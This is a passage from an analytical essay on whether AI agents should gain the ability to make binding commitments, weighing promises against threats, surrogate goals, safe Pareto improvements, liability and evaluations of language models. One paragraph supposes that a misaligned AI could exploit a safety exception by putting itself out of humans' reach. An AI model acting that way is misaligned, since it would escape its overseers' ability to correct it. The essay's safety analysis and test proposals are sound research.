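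That is an argument for promoting the ability, but its strength depends on what threateners can already do. Suppose again that the target refuses half of all credible threats.

| Who can commit | Target expects | Threatener expects |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Threatener only | −5 | 1.5 |
| Both, and the target uses a surrogate goal | −2 | 1.5 |

Giving the target a commitment device saves it 3 points per threat if threateners already have one, but if nobody has one, giving them to everyone leaves the target 2 points worse off. Surrogate goals are therefore a good reason to protect potential victims once threats are credible, but a poor reason to spread a general-purpose device where threats would otherwise be empty. They also do little against a blackmailer who can profit from selling stolen data, since he would rather do that than carry out the surrogate threat of making a platinum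 sphere.

Hammond and colleagues expect people to build agents that can make commitments whether or not anyone promotes the ability. If they are right, the first case is more likely, and developers would have reason to work on these protective uses early, because a surrogate goal can't deflect a threat from someone who has already committed to harming what the target really values.

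## Whether spreading the ability does more good than harm

If everyone had a commitment device, threats that are now empty would become credible, but buyers could also trust sellers they now avoid. Dafoe and colleagues' "Hypothesis that Broad Cooperative Competence is Beneficial" is a starting point for weighing these effects. It holds that large and widely shared gains in the ability to cooperate tend to improve welfare overall. They gave three arguments for it, all weaker when applied to commitment than to cooperation in general.

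One reason to expect more good than harm is that cooperation by definition benefits those who cooperate, while any harm to people left out is a side effect. Dafoe and colleagues think the direct benefits will often outweigh the side effects if many people share the ability, though they concede that this depends on the setting. For example, the dark web's reputation systems help criminals cooperate.

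A commitment need not be cooperative at all. When a threatener binds itself, the direct effect is the target's loss.

The side effects can also be large. Hammond and colleagues describe research on German petrol stations, many of which adopted pricing algorithms from 2017. Adoption raised profit margins by 28% in markets with two competitors, apparently because the algorithms had learned to collude. A binding agreement, which they did not have, would have made the collusion more secure.

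### When both sides can threaten

The second argument is that gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out. If two chess players both train, neither gets ahead, but if two people become better at cooperating, both gain. Dafoe and colleagues say this applies best to coercion that only transfers wealth. For destructive threats, they appeal to deterrence instead.

The promise and threat games can test whether spreading the ability does more good than harm. Suppose an agent uses a commitment device once to sell something to the other agent and once to threaten that agent, and one in ten threatened agents refuses to comply.

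| Who can commit | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 5.5 | −2.2 | 3.3 |
| Both | 3.3 | 3.3 | 6.6 |

When both agents can commit, their gains and losses from threats nearly cancel. Each expects to gain 3.5 points from making threats and lose 4.2 from receiving them, a net loss of 0.7, and it gains 4 from the two sales. But if half of all targets refused, the net loss from threats would be 3.5 points per agent. If there were also two threats for every sale, both agents would end up 3 points worse off than if neither could commit.

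Cancelling fails completely when threats are destructive enough. If both sides lost 100 points each time a threat failed, one failure in fifty would wipe out the gains from trade. The long nuclear peace, which Dafoe and colleagues cite, is weak evidence that deterrence prevents such failures.

The ability may also spread unevenly. A rich firm, for example, can put up a larger deposit than a poor one. When only A can commit, the total rises but B loses 2.2 points, and the hypothesis covers only widely shared gains. Agents with equal commitment devices may still get unequal results, because one that commits slightly earlier can take most of the gains.

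These calculations also assume that agents serve their principals. The Cooperative AI Foundation warns that a misaligned system (one that pursues goals its developers did not intend) would be much more dangerous if it were good at influencing others. It sees this as a reason to be very careful with such abilities until researchers are confident they can align AI systems.

### What larger societies had in common

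The third argument is historical. Single cells joined to form larger organisms, and tribes gave way to cities and then to territorial states. Dafoe and colleagues take this as a sign that large cooperative structures outperform smaller parasitic or rivalrous ones.

But a structure can succeed without benefiting everyone it affects. Dafoe and colleagues note that a more cohesive country may endanger its rivals, and that competition between groups plausibly drove these transitions. They also note that many people think a working state needs a monopoly on violence. States enforce private contracts while trying to stop private parties from using force, so their success is better evidence for spreading the ability to make promises than the ability to make threats.

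### Evolutionary models

Researchers have also studied commitment using evolutionary game theory, in which strategies that earn more tend to spread because players copy them. Han, Pereira and Santos reported in *The emergence of commitments and cooperation* (2012) that commitments can produce cooperation without repeated dealings if the penalty for breaking them is large enough compared with the cost of managing them.

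*Good Agreements Make Good Friends* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2013) works this out for a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once. In its main example, cooperating loses a player 1 point and gives the partner 2. Before the game, a "proposer" offers an agreement, gives up points to arrange it, and cooperates if the partner accepts. A partner that accepts and then defects must compensate the proposer. If the partner refuses, they don't play. The table shows the payoffs if the proposer gives up 0.4 points to arrange the agreement and the compensation is 4 points.

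| Partner | Response to the proposal | Proposer gets | Partner gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another proposer | Accepts and cooperates | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Free-rider | Accepts and cooperates, but never proposes | 0.6 | 1 |
| Fake committer | Accepts and defects | 2.6 | −2 |
| Defector | Refuses | 0 | 0 |

Free-riders do better than proposers when the two meet, but two free-riders defect against each other and get nothing. Proposers have the evolutionary advantage if arranging an agreement takes less than two thirds of a point from their payoff. Above that, free-riders take over. If proposers insist on sharing the deduction, the limit rises to 2 points.

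Enforcement doesn't have to be perfect. With these numbers, fake committers need to lose an average of more than 1.3 points, so compensation of 4 points would work even if they handed it over only a third of the time. Han and colleagues needed a penalty of about 14 points to get as much cooperation by punishing defectors without a prior agreement.

None of the strategies can make a threat, though. A player that refuses an agreement gets 0, the same as from mutual defection, and no proposer can punish it. Han and colleagues consider this an advantage over one-sided punishment, which players may also use against cooperators. But their model therefore shows the value of voluntary agreements and doesn't test what would happen if a player could commit to punishing a refusal.

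In later models, players can still refuse to make agreements. *When agreement-accepting free-riders are a necessary evil for the evolution of cooperation* includes strategies that decline agreements, and in *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (2025) a third party arranges commitments that players can accept or decline. *Institutional Incentives for the Evolution of Committed Cooperation* (2021) argues that encouraging players to join commitments matters as much as making them comply.

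Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021) consider hostile commitments in *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*. They suggest that people evolved honesty and vengefulness partly because these traits commit them to acts that would otherwise be against their interests.

In one of Akdeniz and van Veelen's examples, a person can entrust €3 to a partner, who receives double the amount. If the partner is committed to returning €4, the first person gains €1 and the partner gains €2. In an Ultimatum Game over €4, a responder committed to refusing less than €2 gets half, while an uncommitted one might get nothing. The total is €4 either way. Akdeniz and van Veelen conclude that "even commitment that hurts the common good can evolve", and give the example of mafia bosses who kill subordinates for handing over too little money.

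They also note that people who can choose their partners will look for someone committed to returning money and avoid someone committed to refusing low offers. A market in which agents choose their partners could therefore reward promises and penalise threats. This would do little for ransomware victims, because the criminal chooses them.

Akdeniz and van Veelen describe an experiment by Ellingsen and Johannesson which suggests that threats and promises can both help. One player could invest 60 kronor, which became 100, and the other then proposed how to divide it. More people invested when they could threaten to reject a low offer, but still more invested when the other player could promise a fair one. People usually kept these promises, but current language models often don't keep theirs.

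### Whether the ability will arrive anyway

Hammond and colleagues expect people to build agents that can commit, and there are good reasons to agree. A seller that can bind itself wins customers, so it has a reason to pay for a commitment device. Competition also favours agents that can act without waiting for a person, and smart contracts and trusted hardware already exist.

But markets may be slow to provide the ability. Hammond and colleagues wrote in February 2025 that agents with commitment powers were not yet widespread, and that methods for letting agents read one another's code had no practical uses yet. Reputation systems, contracts and trusted hardware all depend on shared infrastructure, and each firm might wait for others to pay for it, like the free-riders in the evolutionary model. Principals may also prefer to keep the power to override their agents.

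If the ability will arrive anyway, promoting it changes when it arrives, what form it takes and who gets it. Suppose commitment devices do 1 point of net good per year, and promotion brings them forward by three years, for a gain of 3 points. If early work also establishes a safer standard that adds half a point per year, the standard will have added another 3 points after six years and will keep adding more.

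The kind of commitment devices that get built may therefore matter more than when they are built. Firms will tend to build the devices that paying customers want, and those customers can include extortionists. Nobody has the same reason to pay for protecting outsiders, who don't sign the contracts. Public funding could do more good by paying for that protection than by speeding up devices that firms would build themselves.

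The same premise also weakens the case for restriction. A restriction that delays a harmful device by three years prevents only three years of harm, unless something safer takes the device's place in the meantime.

### Limits, identifiers and liability

Hammond and colleagues want to limit which commitments agents may make and where, and also to build other sources of trust that are harder to misuse. The agent identifiers they propose would let reputation work even in markets where traders are otherwise anonymous. *Words are not Wind* (2023) uses an evolutionary model to argue that public joint promises combined with reputation can solve the Prisoner's Dilemma. Reputation matters for agents that deal across borders, where there may be no court that can enforce compensation.

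Reputation can also make threats credible, as Hammond and colleagues admit, though the agent has to bear the losses from carrying them out and escape punishment itself. Those losses do little to deter threats when they are small. A threatener that loses 1 point each time it punishes a target and gains 4 points from each target that gives in recovers the loss with its next success. Much therefore depends on whether others can punish the threatener.

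Liability rules could provide that punishment. Suppose the threatener with the 2-point fine has to compensate its target for the 6 points the target loses when punished. The threatener would then lose 7 points by punishing and only 2 by backing down, so it would back down. The blackmailer who could earn 1 point by selling stolen data would instead lose 5. Both threats would fail even if only one victim in five won compensation.

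Liability can therefore deter threats that the threatener would lose little or even profit by carrying out, which a cap on fines or a requirement for joint consent can't do. But it works only if victims can find the principal and the principal has enough money to pay. A threatener could also commit to a fine for backing down that is larger than the compensation it would owe, unless courts and platforms refused to enforce the fine. And the law would have to exempt legitimate retaliation, such as a cheated buyer's, because that also harms its target. Hammond and colleagues note that the law on agents' contracts and on who is liable for the harm agents cause is still underdeveloped.

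Reputation and liability both require someone to observe what agents do. Hammond and colleagues also want to check the agents' principals, who might claim to run one agent while running another. To protect privacy, they suggest cryptographic proofs that a particular model produced an answer, and methods for computing on encrypted data.

### What restriction would give up

Hammond and colleagues point out that owners can run agents remotely and easily create or delete them. Strangers therefore have good reason to refuse to deal with an agent unless they have some reason to trust it. In the promise game, the two sides lose 4 points each time a sale doesn't happen.

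The loss could be much greater between states. Dafoe and colleagues mention pandemic agreements, which countries face great pressure to break in a crisis, for example by keeping medical supplies for themselves. A state that is growing stronger may be unable to prevent a war unless it can make a binding promise of restraint. AI developers have a similar problem when each would adopt expensive safety measures only if its rivals were bound to do the same.

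Restrictions may also affect honest users most. Suppose there is one threat for every sale, and a ban stops nine in ten sellers but only half of those making threats. If one in ten targets refuses to give in, the ban eliminates 3.6 points of joint gain for every 2.1 points it saves the targets. The ban does more good than harm if a failed threat could cause a disaster, which is a reason to restrict commitments in nuclear command while allowing them in ordinary trade.

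### Comparing the main forms

The forms of commitment also differ in whom they help and harm.

| Form | Promises | Threats | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional, made alone | Limited help, because a partner can exploit a commitment to cooperate | Can force the other side to yield, but two can collide | May suffer from a collision |
| Conditional, made alone | Can solve the Prisoner's Dilemma | Can support extortion | May pay higher prices when shops promise to match one another |
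| Joint contract | Works well if the parties understand the terms | Stops only threats that need the target's signature to be credible | May suffer from an agreement they never signed |
| Revocable for a penalty | Works if the penalty exceeds the gain from cheating | Weakens only threats that are expensive to carry out | Benefit if someone uses the exit to prevent harm |
| Reputation | Works if future dealings are worth more than cheating now | Helps threateners that can bear the losses and escape punishment | Can learn whom to avoid, but criminals can use it too |
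| Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements | Limited direct help | Make failed threats less harmful, but may attract more of them | May escape the damage from a fight |

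## Whether good bargaining judgement should come before commitment ability

Bargaining judgement, which some researchers call bargaining wisdom, is the ability to think through what a commitment will lead to before making it, including how it will interact with other parties' commitments. In a game of chicken, two drivers who each wrongly expect the other to yield will throw out their steering wheels and crash. A better sense of when to remove the wheel would help them, but a more reliable way of removing it would not. If agents can't use commitment devices safely without this judgement, developers might do well to work on it before supplying the devices.

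### What good judgement involves

DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, which sets out plans at the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource. Neither can check what the other has done until later, so both may lock in the demand before finding out that their demands are incompatible.

An agent with good judgement would recognise that the other system faces the same choice and may be about to make the same move, and that the two sides may have different ideas of fairness.

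The agent would want to keep its options open, but some ways of doing so backfire. Each system could commit to demanding 60% unless it finds that the other has made an incompatible demand. DiGiovanni points out that a system known to back down gives the other a reason to demand more, so each may prefer an unconditional commitment.

Some commitments also rule out better agreements for little or no gain. In another of DiGiovanni's examples, A and B are negotiating over the values of a successor system. A demands half the influence. B demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. Each could add a clause saying that if their demands clash, both will try to seize control but neither will use a doomsday device. The clause would apply only if the other side had one too. Neither would have to lower its demand, and both would prefer that fight to the device being used. But if B has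 already bound itself to use the device whatever A proposes, it can no longer adopt the clause.

### The case for judgement first

An agent can acquire commitment devices later, but it can't take back an irrevocable commitment. Suppose the devices would bring 2 points a year in trade, with a 10% chance of an irrevocable mistake that loses 100 points. If three years of work on judgement would cut that chance to 2%, waiting would give up 6 points of trade and save an expected 8.

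Agents may also fail to think of a possibility. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin worry that commitment races might push early AI systems into adopting a policy while they are still unaware of some possibilities. In the version of Chicken used earlier, never yielding is the better policy if more than 88% of other drivers would respond by keeping their steering wheels. Suppose Column estimates that 90% would, and commits to never yielding. It later realises that some drivers' steering fails by accident, which it had never considered, and that the figure should have been 70%. Never yielding was therefore worth −2.5 points on average, compared with 2 for always yielding.

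Macé and colleagues propose that when an agent becomes aware of a new possibility, it should revise its starting beliefs and use them to reassess its commitment. After this revision, Column would start yielding. Seeing Row throw out the wheel would not have been enough to make Column yield, because it had already allowed for that when it chose its policy.

In the discussion of *Open-minded updatelessness*, a commenter objected that any way of revoking a commitment reduces its value. The reply was that an agent gives up no expected value, in the relevant sense, by revoking a commitment when it becomes aware of certain types of opponent. That seems right if opponents can tell when the agent is only pretending to have discovered such an opponent. If Column could claim a discovery whenever yielding became convenient, Row would have a reason to throw out the wheel in the hope that Column would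 yield.

AI agents that are skilled at other tasks may not have good bargaining judgement. DiGiovanni argues in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that agents able to solve collective-action problems may still fail at bargaining. Players in the Prisoner's Dilemma can agree to aim for mutual cooperation, but in Chicken each driver wants the other to swerve, so knowing how to cooperate doesn't settle who does. AI systems also become good at tasks such as programming by making many attempts that someone can check, but a clash between powerful systems might happen only once.

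People could make a bad commitment on an AI system's behalf. DiGiovanni imagines developers who guard against misalignment by forbidding their AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then wiped out humanity, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal to make later threats less harmful. He suggests allowing surrogate goals when the AI cannot reach any humans, and thinks this exception would add very little risk. But the exception would give a misaligned system a reason to put itself out of reach. The scenario is extreme, but it shows how developers could make a far-reaching commitment while seeing it only as an ordinary safety rule.

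DiGiovanni partly accepts the objection that very capable systems would work all this out for themselves. He expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, and AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default. He still argues for acting now, because a conflict could destroy so much and because an early system or its overseers might rule out the better options first.

### The case for not waiting

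In the earlier example of two states, A will be weaker tomorrow, so it attacks today unless B can bind itself to leave A enough. If B spends today improving its judgement, the war will begin before B can commit. B's commitment is also fairly easy to get right, because a range of promised shares would prevent the war. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a war like this breaks out during the three-year wait and loses 100 points. Waiting then gives up 11 points to save 8.

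Agents may also need to make commitments to learn judgement. Practice helped Christoffersen and colleagues' learning agents and the people in Chlaß and Miettinen's bargaining experiment. Practice works best when mistakes are small and frequent. Agents might practise handling rarer disasters in simulations, but good behaviour in a simulation may not carry over to a real crisis.

Delay also puts careful developers at a disadvantage if they are the only ones who wait, because other developers' agents can make binding commitments and theirs can't. A delay that applied to everyone would avoid this, but developers would need a credible agreement to observe it.

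A rule that delayed every commitment until an agent's judgement improved may delay some that an agent with good judgement would make early. DiGiovanni notes that surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. It may also be harder to get others to accept a safe Pareto improvement once one side has moved, so an agent that waits could lose the chance.

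### How better judgement can backfire

The ability to predict what others will do can also help an extortionist. Suppose one is committed to punishing every refusal and loses 1 point each time it punishes. Half its targets would pay up to 3 points to avoid punishment and half would pay up to 6, but it can't tell which are which. Demanding 6 from everyone earns an average of 2.5 points, because half refuse, so it does better by demanding 3. If it learns to tell the two groups apart, it can demand 3 from one and 6 from the other. Its average gain then rises from 3 points to 4.5, at the targets' expense.

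Better predictions can also prevent failed threats. If the less frightened targets would pay only 2 points, a threatener that couldn't identify them would do better to demand 6 from everyone and punish the half who refused. One that could identify them would demand only 2 from them, and nobody would be punished. But the threatener's average gain would also rise from 2.5 points to 4, so more people might find threats worth making.

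In a commitment race, learning about the other side can also weaken an agent. One response is to study bargaining in general before learning about any particular opponent. This would help only if the general lessons applied to the opponents the agent later met.

Merely knowing about safe Pareto improvements could lead an agent to demand more. In DiGiovanni's example, an agent demands 60% of a pie, but would have demanded only 50% had it known that the other side would not take part in a safe Pareto improvement. If the other side doesn't take part and demands 45%, the demands are incompatible, as they would not have been had the agent demanded 50%, and nothing makes the resulting conflict less harmful. DiGiovanni is considering a standard he calls "foreknowledge independence", under which an agent makes the same demand as if it had known beforehand that the other side wouldn't take part. He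 regards it as an open question whether agents need to meet this standard.

Some parts of bargaining judgement may therefore be safer to promote than others. Predicting opponents helps with both trade and threats. An extortionist gains less from being able to notice that a commitment rules out a less destructive fallback, since the fallbacks DiGiovanni has in mind don't change what either side demands. He is still cautious about improving AI systems' general reasoning. For now, he plans to keep a benchmark of how well they can research this subject within the Center, instead of giving it to AI companies as a training target.

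### What tests of current models have found

Language models can understand what the other side wants and still bargain badly. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had agents negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery time and warranty. Each agent had its own private priorities. The researchers gave a ranked summary of the other side's priorities to the buyer, the seller, both or neither, and ran 100 negotiations in each condition.

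A seller who knows that the buyer badly wants quick delivery could offer it in return for a higher price. In their written reasoning, the agents identified such priorities early and accurately. But they often gave the other side what it wanted without gaining enough on their own priorities. When only the seller had the summary, the buyer did better and the seller did worse than when neither had one.

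Informing both sides raised their combined score only from 1.096 to 1.148, on a scale where each side's ideal contract is worth 1. The final agreements depended much more on the first price proposed than on what the agents valued. Cosentino and colleagues then required agents to write down, before each offer, what they would give and what they would ask for. Individual offers looked more strategic, but the final agreements were no more efficient.

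The main model was Qwen3-235B, and the researchers repeated the experiments with DeepSeek-R1. Both date from 2025, so newer models may do better. The agents had no commitment devices, but an agent so strongly influenced by the first price it sees might be easy to exploit by committing to an extreme demand.

Neither this study nor the earlier ones by Sajja and colleagues and by Tang and colleagues tested whether a model would notice that a commitment ruled out a better agreement.

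DiGiovanni's agenda, which the Center published in April 2026, proposes tests for this.

| Weakness | What a failing model would do |
|---|---|
| Harmful commitments | Make or recommend a commitment that could rule out a safe Pareto improvement, even if a user asked for it |
| Missed opportunities | Fail to suggest a safe Pareto improvement where one would clearly help |
| Misunderstanding | Misidentify safe Pareto improvements after reading a definition |
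| Poor reasoning | Reject one because of confusion about the other side's incentives, or be too confident about questions that experts dispute |
| Haste | Commit without looking into alternatives, despite having the time and tools |

For example, a user might ask a model to instruct a sub-agent to demand 60% and ignore every counterproposal. A good answer would warn that ignoring counterproposals could rule out a less harmful way to settle a clash. The plan is to start with conversations like this, then test agents that negotiate with each other through sub-agents, and later use more realistic simulated environments.

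DiGiovanni reports anecdotally that current models are mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with substantial context, though they help with some tasks. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026), the group has since posted a brief report on its first tests of whether models will make commitments that unwisely rule out these improvements. It is also building a benchmark of how well models understand safe Pareto improvements, but has very few people to do the work.

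The tests focus on clear mistakes, partly because changing a model's bargaining behaviour more broadly could have harmful side effects. For instance, a model trained to distrust all commitments might delay adopting a surrogate goal until it was too late. DiGiovanni's follow-up guide, *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (2026), discusses what should count as a clear mistake ("SPI" stands for safe Pareto improvement).

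DiGiovanni thinks clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes prompts, and he is unsure how well results from current models will apply to future ones. Even a low failure rate could be dangerous if the mistakes were irrevocable. An agent with a 1% chance of making such a mistake in each of 100 independent decisions would have about a 63% chance of making at least one.

Researchers can test surrogate goals more directly. A target's policy works as intended if the target gives in equally often to threats against the surrogate and threats against its real goal, when the threats are equally credible and carrying them out would hurt the threatener about equally. DiGiovanni notes that an agent can follow such a policy without changing its values more broadly. Oesterheld and colleagues built test scenarios, including one in which an airport official negotiates landing fees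 with an airline. The scenarios vary in the tone of the negotiation and in what the threat is aimed at, including surrogates and things that don't matter.

### Which commitments could come early

The arguments for waiting apply least to commitments that are small, reversible and jointly signed. A seller that puts down a 2-point deposit can lose only 2 points by misjudging whether it can deliver. Any limit on the size of commitments should apply to a principal's total exposure, because thousands of copies of one model could all accept the same bad clause. Regulators would have to watch for contracts that harm outsiders, such as agreements to fix prices. Reversibility helps more in trade than in a game of Chicken, where an easy way out can encourage both drivers to commit.

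The same arguments support delaying irrevocable commitments that one agent makes alone, especially if they bind its successors or trigger severe punishments automatically. The 60% demand and the doomsday device are examples. Clauses that allow a less destructive fallback are a reasonable exception, as are surrogate goals if they must come before other commitments. Mutual disarmament may also be suitable early on if each side can detect violations, as in the commitments studied in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*.

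The table extends the earlier calculation. It assumes that small, reversible, joint commitments would bring in three quarters of the trade without risking an irrevocable mistake, and that a joint agreement to prevent the war would have a 1% chance of going badly wrong. All figures are expected losses in points.

| Policy | Trade given up | Irrevocable mistakes | War | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
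| Allow everything now | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Allow nothing for three years | 6 | 2 | 5 | 13 |
| Allow small, reversible, joint commitments now and the rest later | 1.5 | 2 | 5 | 8.5 |
| Do the same, but also allow the joint agreement to prevent war | 1.5 | 3 | 0 | 4.5 |

The last policy does best because it delays most of the dangerous commitments but not the one that prevents a war. But if allowing everything now carried only a 1% chance of an irrevocable mistake, its expected loss would fall to 1 point, less than the trade lost under any other policy. Current tests of language models are too limited to show which figure is closer to the truth.
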